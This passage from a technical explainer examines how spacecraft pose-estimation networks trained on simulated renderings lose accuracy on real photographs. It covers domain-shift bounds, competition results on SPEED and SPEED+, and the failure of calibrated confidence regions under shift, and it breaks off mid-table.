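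Renderings of a satellite can contain shortcuts too. A solar panel may have the same regular texture at every angle, and surface brightness follows one simple formula. A network could use either to estimate pose. Geirhos and colleagues report that standard image networks depend strongly on texture and largely ignore overall shape. They classify a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant. Park and colleagues noted surface texture as one of the differences between the SPEED+ renderings and the mockup, so it is a plausible source of the shared loss. Dolgov's results fit this explanation but do not identify which features the networks used.

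Enlarging the training set doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut, because if the same renderer draws ten times as many images, the same accidental relationship appears ten times as often. The network's design can matter more. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network that connected every pixel to its first layer separately, and they report that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut for stars and moons. A convolutional design builds in the assumption that position is irrelevant, which the training images alone could not have supplied.

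### Bounds on the loss in use

An engineer who cannot rule out shortcuts may still hope to limit the damage by measuring how different P and Q are. The simplest limit uses the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), the measure that Dolgov applied to pixel histograms. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set of cases. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, then

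L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + M · TV(P, Q)

Turning P into Q requires moving a share TV(P, Q) of the probability from some cases to others. In the worst case, all of that share moves from cases with zero loss to cases with the maximum loss M.

The bound is useful when the shift affects few images. If 5% of the images in use contain flare and the rest follow P, the distance is at most 0.05, so the average loss rises by at most 5% of M. The network may still fail on every image with flare.

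Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, separate changes in the images from changes in the correct answers. Their bounds are for classifiers, which answer a yes-or-no question such as whether the target is more than ten metres away. For a classifier h, the first bound is

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + 2·TV(P, Q) + D

Here TV compares only the images. D measures how often the correct answer to the same image differs between the two settings, averaged over P or Q, whichever gives the smaller value. For pose, D should be close to zero, since identical images of the same satellite normally show the same pose. The factor of 2 comes from their definition of distance. *Lecture 2*, a set of Columbia University course slides by Tian (2024), gives a related result with the total variation distance counted once.

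For SPEED+, the total variation bound is too loose to be of any use. Dolgov's comparison of pixel brightness found a distance of 0.83 between renderings and sunlamp images. Whole images contain at least as much information as single pixels, so the distance between the two populations of images cannot be smaller than that. The maximum rotation error is π, and Dolgov's unaugmented networks had an average error of 0.32 radians on renderings. The upper limit for sunlamp images is therefore no lower than

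0.32 + π × 0.83 ≈ 2.9 radians

Random guessing gives an average error of about 2.2 radians, so the network could stay within this bound and still do worse than guessing. For lightbox images, with a distance of 0.68, the bound is still about 2.5 radians. The true distances are probably close to 1, because renderings and photographs are easy to tell apart. At a distance of 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible error.

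Ben-David and colleagues see two faults in total variation. It cannot be estimated accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it counts every difference between the images, including those that have no effect on the classifier. They replace it with a distance that depends on H, the set of classifiers that a given design can represent:

error_Q(h) ≤ error_P(h) + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

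Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of images from P and some fraction of images from Q. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these two fractions across all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest combined error on P and Q that any single classifier in H can achieve.

In the two-weight example, suppose the question is whether the target is farther away than 3, and every image in use has width 2 and brightness 6. A classifier that uses only width and one that uses only brightness agree on every image from P and disagree on every image from Q, so ½·d is 1. The classifier that uses only width is always right, so λ is 0. The bound then allows an error rate of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The trained network reaches this rate because it estimates 4 for every image from Q and so wrongly answers yes. The distance d is large when classifiers that agree in training can disagree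 in use, which is the danger that underspecification creates.

In principle, engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images, for instance by training a classifier to tell the two populations apart. But the estimate adds an allowance for sampling error,

4·√((2V·log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where m is the number of images from each population and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. V is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of images that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. Even with V at only 1,000, far below what one would expect of a modern network, the 2,791 sunlamp images and δ = 0.05 give an allowance of about 10. An error rate cannot exceed 1.

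λ is a separate obstacle because measuring it requires labelled images from Q. If glare hides so much of the satellite that no network could work out its pose, λ is large, and making the two sets of images look more alike will not help. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) also notes that reducing the distance can be insufficient when no classifier has a low error on both populations.

### What extra assumptions could justify

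Estimating a network's error on new images requires assumptions, even when unlabelled photographs of the target are available. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves this by considering two possible worlds with the same labelled training data and the same unlabelled images from deployment, but different correct answers for some of those images. At least one classifier then has a different error in each world. Because the available data are identical, no method can estimate that error correctly in both.

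Optics and geometry determine how a satellite appears in each pose, which is a good reason to reject many such worlds as unrealistic. But the training images do not contain this knowledge, so in practice engineers have to decide which assumptions they can defend.

The easiest case is covariate shift with overlap. Covariate shift means that the images change in frequency but the correct answer for each image stays the same. If every image in use could also have occurred in training, engineers can correct the validation loss by giving each image the weight

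weight(x) = frequency of x in Q / frequency of x in P

Suppose a network's average pose score is 0.02 without the Earth in the background and 0.06 with it. If half the validation images show the Earth, the overall average is 0.04. On an approach where 95% of the frames show it, the expected score is 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.058. This estimate requires no new labels, but it assumes that the validation and approach images within each group are otherwise alike.

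The method fails for flare that never appeared in training, because calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) therefore bases its algorithm on the assumption that most of the target population falls in regions the training population also covers. It also describes a cluster assumption, under which images with the same label form groups separated by nearly empty regions. This assumption suits separate categories better than pose, which changes continuously as the satellite turns.

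A different assumption, smoothness, can work without overlap. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the term for changed answers in earlier bounds has no definite value where the populations do not overlap, because training data do not determine the correct answer there. They instead pair images from P with nearby images from Q. In simplified notation, their bound is

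L_Q(f) ≤ L_P(f) + K·(average distance between paired images) + K′·(average difference between their correct answers)

K limits how quickly the network's loss can change as the image changes, and K′ limits how quickly the correct answer can change. For the two-weight network, suppose each image is paired with an otherwise identical one in which flare has raised the brightness by 4. The correct answer is the same for both images. The weight on brightness is 0.5, so the estimate can change by at most 0.5 × 4 = 2. The error, measured as an absolute difference in distance, is exactly 2, so the bound could not be tighter in this case.

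The bound is harder to apply to large image networks because their K is difficult to calculate. In their image experiments, Chen and Xia applied it only to the final layer, using the earlier layers' features as inputs. On PACS, a set of object pictures in different visual styles, the estimated bound followed the trend of the error but was much too high. Their method also needs labelled examples from both populations, which are unlikely to exist before a spacecraft's first visit to its target.

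Engineers can also build physical knowledge into the network. In the two-weight example, they could fix the weight on brightness at zero because brightness is an unreliable guide to distance. Training would then set the weight on width to 1, and flare would cause no error. A keypoint pipeline similarly builds in geometry through the camera equation, which holds in any light. But this protects only the solver, not the network that locates the keypoints.

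### When a shift does no harm

A large distance between P and Q does not imply a large loss. If the training targets in the two-weight example are at distances from 1 to 10, and the network is then given one at distance 50 without flare, both features equal 50 and the estimate is correct. The training and test populations do not overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, but the loss is zero because the shift changed the features without changing their relationship to the answer.

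Chen and Xia produced a similar result in simulation. They generated ten-number inputs and labelled them using logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They then trained a model of the same form. Shifting the inputs in a random direction changed the error only slightly, because the model had learned the true formula closely enough to work on the shifted inputs.

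A shift can also reduce the loss. In the example with the Earth in the background, an approach with the Earth in only 5% of frames would lower the expected pose score from 0.04 to 0.022. Networks that do better on familiar images have often been observed to do better on unfamiliar ones too, but the bounds don't imply this. To measure how much accuracy a network loses under particular lighting, engineers need images taken in that lighting with known poses.

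## How much accuracy is lost on real images

Stanford and ESA held their first public pose competition in 2019, using an earlier and smaller dataset called SPEED. Teams trained on 12,000 labelled renderings of Tango and five labelled photographs of a mockup. The organisers ranked entries on 2,998 other renderings and also scored them on 300 photographs, which did not count towards the ranking.

*Satellite Pose Estimation Challenge* (2019), the organisers' own account, reports that 48 teams took part and that most scored worse on the photographs. The ten best entries had these pose scores:

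| Place | Team | Renderings | Photographs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | UniAdelaide | 0.009 | 0.375 | 39.9 |
| 2 | EPFL_cvlab | 0.022 | 0.114 | 5.3 |
| 3 | pedro_fairspace | 0.057 | 0.156 | 2.7 |
| 4 | Team_Platypus | 0.070 | 1.720 | 24.5 |
| 5 | motokimura1 | 0.076 | 0.601 | 7.9 |
| 6 | Magpies | 0.139 | 1.266 | 9.1 |
| 7 | GabrielA | 0.242 | 2.621 | 10.8 |
| 8 | stainsby | 0.371 | 5.000 | 13.5 |
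| 9 | VSI_Feeney | 0.466 | 1.599 | 3.4 |
| 10 | jblumenkamp | 0.886 | 4.242 | 4.8 |

Dolgov calculated the ratios in the last column, which run from 2.7 to 40 with a median of 8.5. On renderings, the winning network's average errors were 0.41 degrees in rotation and about 3 centimetres in position. Its score of 0.375 on photographs would mean a rotation error of 21 degrees if every position were perfect.

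Two entries scored above 4 on the photographs. Rotation error cannot exceed π (about 3.14), so position error must account for the rest. The eighth-placed network's position error must have averaged at least 1.9 times the distance to the target.

The three teams that did better on the photographs all finished outside the top ten. The organisers suggest that these teams may have done better because the photographs show a limited range of poses. If those poses were easier than average, the ratios in the table understate the loss.

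Among the top ten entries, networks that located keypoints and passed them to a geometric solver had an average rotation error of 1.3 degrees on renderings, compared with 9.8 degrees for networks that output the pose directly. The difference between the two designs was less clear on photographs. Scores were 4.8 to 40 times worse than on renderings for the solver-based entries and 2.7 to 24 times worse for the others.

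### Networks trained only on renderings

SPEED+ replaced the 300 photographs with 9,531 that cover the full range of orientations. Park and colleagues trained three networks on its renderings alone and measured their average rotation errors:

| Network | What it outputs | Renderings | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft Pose Network | Likely orientations and their weights | 7.8° | 65.1° | 93.0° |
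| Keypoint Regression Network | Keypoint coordinates | 3.7° | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| HigherHRNet | Keypoint heatmaps | 1.5° | 34.7° | 47.8° |

Random guessing gives about 126 degrees. All three networks therefore still get some information from the photographs, but none could guide a docking.

The photographs show enough of the satellite for a network to make smaller errors than these. When Park and colleagues trained the Keypoint Regression Network on photographs, using five-fold cross-validation within each set, the average error fell to 6.2 degrees on lightbox and 5.3 degrees on sunlamp. Each sunlamp run had only about 2,200 training images, compared with 47,966 renderings.

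Most of the photographs therefore contain enough information to determine the pose, and most of the accuracy loss comes from the difference between training and test images. However, the networks trained on photographs had an advantage they would not have on a real mission, because they could learn to use the mockup's infrared markers and mounting holes.

### The 2021 competition

The second competition ran from October 2021 to March 2022 and ranked teams on the photographs. ESA named TangoUnchained the winner on lightbox and lava1302 the winner on sunlamp, with a team called VPU second on both. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, give the errors behind these three teams' scores:

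| Team | Lightbox rotation | Lightbox position | Lightbox score | Sunlamp rotation | Sunlamp position | Sunlamp score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained | 3.2° | 1.8% | 0.073 | 4.3° | 1.5% | 0.090 |
| VPU | 4.6° | 2.2% | 0.101 | 2.8° | 1.2% | 0.061 |
| lava1302 | 6.7° | 4.8% | 0.165 | 2.7° | 1.1% | 0.059 |

Position error is given as a percentage of the distance to the target. Errors were much larger further down the rankings, where the tenth-placed teams scored 0.62 on lightbox and 0.82 on sunlamp.

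The three leading teams scored far better than Park and colleagues' three networks, but their scores do not measure how much accuracy a newly launched network would lose, because all three teams trained on the test photographs, which competitors had without labels. ESA acknowledged that developers would not normally have such images before a mission and said it released them to encourage participation and a wider variety of techniques.

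*Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Bravo Pérez-Villar, García-Martín and Bescós, 2022) gives an idea of how much worse VPU's network was before it had learned from the photographs. A basic version trained only on renderings scored 0.035 on renderings, 1.18 on lightbox and 1.23 on sunlamp. The official labels were secret, so the team scored the network against poses that its own system had estimated for about 30% of the photographs. Some of those poses are probably wrong, and the system may have found these photographs easier than the rest, so the lightbox and sunlamp scores are only rough.

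VPU and lava1302 did better on sunlamp than on lightbox, unlike networks trained only on renderings, which do worse on sunlamp. The network that Park and colleagues trained on photographs also did slightly better on sunlamp. Harsh light therefore seems to reduce accuracy mainly because it is unfamiliar. Sunlamp may also be easier because the organisers discarded its worst frames and only the lightbox images have the Earth in the background.

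### Which improvements carry over to photographs

The systems in a competition differ in many ways at once. Dolgov instead modified one simple network a step at a time to see which changes that improved results on renderings also improved them on photographs.

The network was the pretrained ResNet-50 with a small head that output the pose directly. Dolgov trained four versions of it on renderings of Tango. The backbone was frozen in two versions, and its last stage was trained along with the head in the other two. One version of each kind used augmentation, which alters training images at random. Dolgov trained each version three times with different random seeds and used only renderings to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run, so the photographs did not influence training or selection.

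These are the average rotation errors without augmentation, along with those of an earlier, weaker version:

| Version | Renderings | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone, 4,000 images, simpler features | 95° | 112° | 117° |
| Frozen backbone, 28,000 images, richer features | 59° | 101° | 114° |
| Last stage also trained, 28,000 images | 18° | 67° | 88° |

Between the first row and the second, Dolgov gave the head seven times as many images and replaced the backbone's 1,000 scores for everyday object categories with 2,048 of its general features. The two changes contributed about equally to an improvement of 0.62 radians on renderings. The improvement was 0.20 radians on lightbox and only 0.05 on sunlamp, less than twice the spread between seeds. Tuning the head's training gave a further improvement of 0.10 radians on renderings but no reliable improvement on either set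 of photographs.

Training the last stage of the backbone had a different effect. It lowered the error on renderings by a further 0.71 radians, and this time most of the gain carried over:

lightbox: 0.595 / 0.713 = 83%

sunlamp: 0.452 / 0.713 = 63%

A frozen backbone supplies features learned from everyday photographs. Training on more renderings can improve how the head combines those features, but some combinations may work only under the renderer's lighting. Training the last stage changes the features themselves and may make them respond more to the satellite's shape. Dolgov's results are consistent with this explanation, though they do not show what the features respond to. Updated normalisation statistics alone cannot explain the gain, since they made the frozen network worse.

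Even the best version without augmentation estimated position poorly under harsh light. Its position error averaged 3.6% of the distance on renderings, 17% on lightbox images and 31% on sunlamp images. Using a single position chosen from the training labels for every sunlamp image would give an error of 33%.

The experiment covers only one simple estimator on one dataset, and an error of 18 degrees on renderings is already too large for navigation. Dolgov shrank each whole frame to 512 by 320 pixels instead of cropping it around the satellite, so an object one metre wide spans only about 80 pixels at ten metres. Three seeds are too few to detect differences of 0.1 radians on sunlamp. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which gains carry over than about how accurate a well-designed network would be.

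### Accuracy on the line

Dolgov compares these results with a pattern that Miller, Taori and colleagues described in 2021 as "accuracy on the line". Across many networks and many kinds of shift, accuracy on unfamiliar data is often close to a linear function of accuracy on familiar data. In terms of error, the relationship is

error on photographs ≈ a + b × error on renderings

where a and b are constants for a given pair of image sets. If the relationship holds with a large b, engineers can make a network better on photographs simply by making it better on renderings.

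Park and D'Amico's results for spacecraft follow this pattern fairly well. They trained 31 networks of different designs and sizes on the same renderings, with the same heavy augmentation and training schedule. Average rotation errors ranged from 0.5 to 1.6 degrees on renderings, 3.7 to 14.7 on lightbox and 5.2 to 26.1 on sunlamp. The correlation between error on renderings and error on photographs is about 0.9 for both sets of photographs, and above 0.8 without the weakest network. On average, a network with one degree less error on renderings has roughly 10 degrees less on lightbox and 20 less on sunlamp.

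The relationship between error on renderings and error on lightbox images is too loose to predict the result for a particular network. Two of the 31 networks had nearly equal errors on renderings, 0.70 and 0.71 degrees, but errors of 4.3 and 7.9 degrees on lightbox images.

In Dolgov's experiment, the frozen networks also lie roughly on a line, but it is nearly flat. Each radian of improvement on renderings goes with an improvement of 0.32 radians on lightbox and 0.11 on sunlamp. If the network with the trained last stage had followed the sunlamp line, its error would have been about

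1.99 − 0.11 × 0.71 = 1.91 radians

Its actual error was 1.53 radians. Training the last stage moved the network off the line, to a much better position.

Changing the training images can lower a network's error on renderings while raising its error on real images. When Park and D'Amico removed three of their stronger kinds of augmentation from one network's training, its error on renderings fell slightly, from 0.72 to 0.64 degrees, but its error on the sunlamp images rose from 8.5 to 13.2 degrees.

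These experiments suggest that the pattern holds best when networks differ in size or design but learn all their weights from the same images in the same way. A larger or better pretrained network may then have features that work on both kinds of image. The pattern is a poor guide when the gain comes from fitting fixed features more closely to renderings, or when engineers change the training images. This interpretation is reasonable, but there are too few experiments to establish it as a rule.

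### Why ratios flatter weak networks

Without augmentation, Dolgov's network with the trained last stage had a pose score of 0.353 on renderings, 1.335 on lightbox and 1.845 on sunlamp. The winner of the 2019 competition scored 0.375 on its photographs, which is far better than either of Dolgov's results on real images, even allowing for the different image sets. Dolgov's network looks much more robust only when each score is compared with the same network's score on renderings: it got worse by 3.8 times on lightbox and 5.2 times on sunlamp, while the 2019 winner got worse by 40 times.

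The ratio is small because it divides by the network's error on renderings, which was already large for Dolgov's network. A program that ignores the image and always gives the same pose scores about 2.6 on both renderings and sunlamp, so its ratio is about 1, the same as that of a network that loses no accuracy on sunlamp.

A network that does poorly on renderings also has less accuracy to lose. If its errors on photographs are no worse than those of the fixed pose, a score of 0.353 on renderings can increase by a factor of at most 7.3, while a score of 0.0094 could increase by a factor of more than 270.

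Park and D'Amico provide an example with a single network design, which they trained both from random weights and from weights already trained on everyday photographs:

| Starting weights | Renderings | Lightbox | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.4° | 41.6° | 6.5 |
| Pretrained | 0.75° | 5.0° | 6.6 |

The ratios are almost identical, although the pretrained network is about eight times as accurate on the photographs. The difference between the two errors can also mislead, because it shrinks if a change makes the network worse on renderings. For navigation, the error on photographs is the more useful figure.

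### Why averages hide rare large errors

That figure is usually an average over the images in a set, and networks with the same average can fail in very different ways. The most accurate of Park and D'Amico's 31 networks had a mean lightbox error of 3.65 degrees, with a standard deviation of 15.14 degrees. Errors cannot be negative, so a standard deviation more than four times the mean implies a few errors are very large.

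Suppose a network is wrong by 1.5 degrees on 98 of every 100 images and by 110 degrees on the other two. The mean is then

0.98 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 110 = 3.7 degrees

and the standard deviation is 15.2 degrees. Both are very close to the reported values. The real errors need not follow this pattern, but it shows what an average of under 4 degrees can include. At one image every two seconds, a ten-minute approach produces 300 images, and 2% of them is six. Those six could come one after another if the same glare caused them all.

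A few poses computed from badly misplaced keypoints can also dominate the mean error. The Keypoint Regression Network's mean position error on sunlamp was 14.6 metres, although no target in the set was more than about ten metres away.

Dolgov's networks failed more broadly. Across the six runs that trained the last stage, with and without augmentation, the median rotation error was 40 to 53 degrees on lightbox and 64 to 88 on sunlamp. Rejecting a few outliers would not make these networks usable, because half of the errors were larger than that. Engineers need the median and the largest errors as well as the mean to choose between discarding occasional measurements and retraining the network.

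### New backgrounds and lens flare within a simulator

The SPEED+ photographs differ from the renderings in many ways at once, so results on them do not show how much harm a new background or a lens flare does by itself. *Data Lifecycle Management in Evolving Input Distributions for Learning-based Aerospace Applications* (Banerjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) came closer to separating these effects by using only simulated images. The images were made for ExoRomper, an experiment aboard the small satellite Slingshot 1. ExoRomper's cameras face a movable model spacecraft, and the images show the model as the cameras would see it in orbit.

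The researchers trained a pose network on just 300 images, all with empty space behind the model. They then tested it on more images with a space background, images with the Earth in the background, and images with lens flare. For each kind, they tracked the loss over successive batches for both the original network and versions retrained on labelled images from earlier batches.

Banerjee and colleagues found that the loss on the familiar space backgrounds stayed roughly constant whether or not they retrained the network, and concluded that it had probably already converged on such images. Retraining did lower the loss on the unfamiliar images, which had Earth backgrounds or lens flare, so the original network had errors there that further learning could remove.

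Banerjee and colleagues plot the losses for each kind of image but describe only the trends in words, so the experiment is better evidence that both changes matter than of how many degrees of error either one adds. The training set of 300 images is also tiny, and a network trained on tens of thousands might perform better on a new background. Still, the result shows that a shift can occur even when the renderer and camera stay the same.

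### Tests on images taken in orbit

The mockup has different materials from the real satellite, and the laboratory limits distances to about ten metres. The 25 flight images of Tango are a more direct test.

The Keypoint Regression Network, trained only on renderings, had an average rotation error of 86 degrees on these images, close to its 81 degrees on sunlamp. Park and colleagues trained it five times with different seeds and compared the distribution of its pose scores on the flight images with those on the two laboratory sets. The distributions roughly overlapped, which Park and colleagues took as a sign that laboratory photographs can stand in for flight images in robustness tests.

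Park and D'Amico's later results are much better but less consistent. Of their 31 networks, 15 had average errors below 3 degrees on the flight images, with the best at 1.9. Six had errors above 16 degrees, and the worst reached 38. Augmentation made a large difference. One network had an average error of 2.2 degrees with the full set of augmentations and 36 without the three stronger kinds.

For 21 of the 31 networks, the flight images were easier than lightbox. This is plausible because the laboratory sets cover more orientations and include deliberately difficult lighting. Error on renderings has a correlation of about 0.9 with error on the laboratory sets, but only about 0.55 with error on the flight images.

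There are only 25 flight images, so a single failure can greatly change the mean error. The network EfficientNet-B0 had a mean error of 8.6 degrees on these images, with a standard deviation of 31 degrees across images. An error of 160 degrees on one image and 2.3 degrees on each of the other 24 would produce almost exactly those figures. When Park and D'Amico trained this network three times with different seeds, the standard deviation of its mean error across the three runs was 4.0 degrees on the flight images but only 0.3 degrees on lightbox.

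Both teams also supplied the correct box around the satellite, so the flight test does not measure how well the networks find it. All 25 images show the same satellite, from a single mission. They can show that a network fails on real images, as the Keypoint Regression Network did, but they are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if a network handled all 25 correctly, and the images were independent samples of the images a mission would capture, its true failure rate could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence.

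## Whether the network's stated confidence survives the shift

How much damage a wrong pose does depends on its stated uncertainty, which helps set the navigation filter's gain. For a single quantity such as distance, the gain is

gain = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance of the filter's own prediction and R is the stated variance of the network's measurement. Suppose the prediction is correct, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the network's distance is 3 metres too long. If the stated standard deviation is 3 metres, the gain is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the filter's estimate moves by 0.3 metres. If it is 0.2 metres, the gain is 1/(1 + 0.04) = 0.96 and the estimate moves by 2.9 metres.

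A filter can use the same measurement noise covariance, R, for every image. Francesch Huc and D'Amico set theirs using a standard deviation of 1.64 degrees per axis for the change in orientation between two images. If errors are normally distributed, that implies a median total error of about 2.5 degrees. On one of two approach sequences photographed under lightbox conditions, the median error was 4.8 degrees, and over a quarter of the estimated directions of motion were nearly reversed. They consider closing this gap a prerequisite for flight.

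R could instead change from image to image, and the obvious source for it is the network's own confidence.

### Why a raw score is not a probability

For networks that output heatmaps, the confidence in a keypoint is usually the value of the brightest pixel. Software can divide each pixel's value by the total so that the values add up to 1, but this doesn't make them true probabilities of where the keypoint is. If a heatmap has three candidate pixels with values 8, 1 and 1, the highest gets 0.8 whether the 8 came from the antenna tip or from a reflection.

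Even on familiar images, the height of the peak depends on an arbitrary choice in training. Gu, Chen and Yao (2023), in *On the Calibration of Human Pose Estimation*, analysed networks that locate the joints of the human body. Engineers train these networks to draw a blurred dot of a chosen width w around each joint. If the joint's labelled position varies with a standard deviation of σ, a perfectly trained network draws a peak of height

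w² / (w² + σ²)

With σ at 2 pixels, the confidence is 0.5 for a dot width of 2 pixels and 0.8 for a width of 4, although the network is equally accurate in both cases.

These scores still contain some information about which poses are more accurate. Gu and colleagues measured average precision, which is higher when a network gives its better poses higher confidence. When they replaced one network's scores with a constant, its average precision fell from 72.4 to 67.5. When they used each pose's true accuracy as its confidence, average precision was 75.6.

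A network's confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the network is right, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that advances in network design and training had made classifiers more accurate but worse calibrated. The simplest remedy it tested, and often the most effective, was temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. Engineers choose that number using held-out data, so it may not suit other data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that calibration error rose under distribution shift for every model tested, even after temperature scaling. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran a large benchmark of uncertainty methods on shifted data. Later spacecraft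 studies cite it as evidence that uncertainty estimates deteriorate under shift.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction uses labelled images to measure how large a region around the network's answer must be to contain the true answer at a chosen rate. The region's coverage is the share of cases in which it contains the true answer. The method does not need the network's score to be a probability. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it assumes nothing about the model and very little about the distribution of the data.

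Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most common version, which has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration images that played no part in training.
2. Choose an error score that is larger when the network's output agrees less with the true answer, and compute it for each calibration image.
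3. Choose a target coverage 1 − α. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold τ.
4. For a new image, output the set of all answers whose score would be at most τ.

Suppose the score is the rotation error, and nine calibration images give errors of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3, 3.0 and 6.5 degrees. For a target of 80%, the rank is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so τ is 3.0 degrees, and the prediction set for a new image is every orientation within 3.0 degrees of the network's estimate. For a target of 90%, the rank is 9 and τ is 6.5 degrees. For 95%, the rank rounds up to 10, but there are only nine scores, so the set must include every orientation.

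The new image also has a rotation error, though nobody can observe it. If that error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking, it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth calibration error. The same argument gives the general guarantee, if no two scores are equal:

1 − α ≤ probability that the set contains the true answer ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable too, although each card changes the odds for the next. Yang and Pavone (2023) point out in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees* that frames from a single video usually aren't exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. They tested their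 method on a dataset whose creators had divided the possible viewing directions into equal pieces and taken at most one image from each.

A change of camera or lighting can also break exchangeability. Suppose five photographs under harsh light give rotation errors of 2, 5, 9, 20 and 70 degrees. The prediction set still extends 3.0 degrees from each estimate, as it did on renderings, so it contains the true orientation in only one of the five photographs. The growth in error can't be detected from the size of the set.

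Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over images. If 5% of images contain flare and the prediction set misses the true pose in all of them, overall coverage is still 90% as long as it is 94.7% on the rest. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. At a 90% target, coverage varies between calibration sets of 200 images with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, or about 1 point for sets of 1,000. With 200 calibration images, Yang and Pavone measured coverage generally within 5 points of the target for eight small objects on a table.

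The coverage guarantee also holds when the score is useless. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score that is random noise, which produces a random selection of answers just large enough to reach the target coverage. Coverage therefore means little unless the size of the region is also known.

### Fixed regions around a regressed pose

Dolgov calibrated regions for the networks that regress the pose directly, using 1,000 fresh renderings for each network and a target coverage of 90%. Orientation was scored by rotation error, which gives a cone of orientations around the estimate, and position by error in metres, which gives a sphere. On another 1,000 renderings, coverage was between 87.7% and 91.4%, about as expected.

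These are the results for orientation across three training runs of each version:

| Version | Cone angle | Coverage on lightbox | Coverage on sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 124–132° | 63.6–71.0% | 53.4–59.1% |
| Frozen backbone, with augmentation | 136–138° | 75.1–76.3% | 69.8–71.0% |
| Last stage also trained | 26–31° | 21.5–26.7% | 9.0–12.9% |
| Last stage also trained, with augmentation | 28–33° | 32.6–38.0% | 12.6–15.4% |

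For the networks with a trained last stage, regions meant to contain 90% of orientations contained 9 to 15% on sunlamp and 21 to 38% on lightbox. Re-estimating the networks' normalisation statistics from unlabelled photographs raised coverage only to 11 to 20% on sunlamp and 24 to 40% on lightbox.

The frozen networks keep more coverage because their cones are enormous. The share of all orientations within an angle a of a given one, with a in radians, is

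(a − sin a) / π

A cone of 0.5 radians (29 degrees) contains 0.7% of all orientations, while the frozen networks' cones contain 42 to 56%. The weakest frozen version, which Dolgov trained on only 4,000 images, had the best sunlamp coverage, at 83 to 85%. But its cones contained about 80% of all orientations, so they were no help in steering.

Position coverage also fell sharply, to 33 to 35% on lightbox and 14 to 18% on sunlamp for the networks with a trained last stage and no augmentation. On sunlamp, the sphere contained the true position for 58.4% of the nearest fifth of targets but only 0.1% of the farthest fifth. These networks placed distant targets much too close, so their errors grew with distance while the sphere stayed the same size. Even on renderings, coverage fell from 92.9% for the nearest fifth to 80.9% for the farthest. Dividing the error by the distance reversed the pattern,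 giving 73.9% coverage for the nearest targets and 96.4% for the farthest.

The cone for the networks with a trained last stage and no augmentation would have to grow to about 160 degrees to reach 90% on sunlamp. A cone that wide covers 78% of all orientations, so correct calibration would have revealed the failure but would not have made the networks usable.

The experiment shows that error bars measured on renderings are badly wrong on photographs. It cannot show whether a confidence score computed for each image would have given some warning, because these networks output a pose and no such score, and calibration attached a region of the same size to every image. Dolgov's conclusion that the model "does not know it is failing" is therefore somewhat broader than the experiment supports.

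### Keypoint disks and silent failures

Keypoint networks do produce such a score. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, used it to build regions with Yang and Pavone's method. The error score for an image is

s = the largest value of pₖ · eₖ over all keypoints

where pₖ is the peak of keypoint k's heatmap, after scaling so that the pixels add up to 1, and eₖ is the distance in pixels from the peak to the true keypoint. The score is highest when a keypoint has both a sharp peak and a large error.

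Calibration gives a threshold τ as before. In a new image, the method draws a disk around each estimated keypoint, with radius

rₖ = τ / pₖ

The disks widen as the network's confidence falls. If τ is 1, a keypoint with a peak of 0.1 gets a disk of 10 pixels, and one with a peak of 0.02 gets a disk of 50. The guarantee covers all the true keypoints at once because the score uses the worst keypoint.

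The pose set then consists of every pose that places all eleven of Tango's keypoints inside their disks. It contains the true pose exactly when every disk contains its true keypoint, so it has the same coverage as the disks.

Sometimes no pose fits all the disks, so the pose set is empty. This is a useful warning, since an empty set cannot contain the true pose. Chenni and colleagues separate these cases from silent failures, in which the set contains some poses but not the true one, and nothing in the output reveals the failure.

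They trained a heatmap network on SPEED+ renderings, calibrated it on held-out renderings, and tested it on all the photographs:

| Images | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| Lightbox | 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| Lightbox | 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
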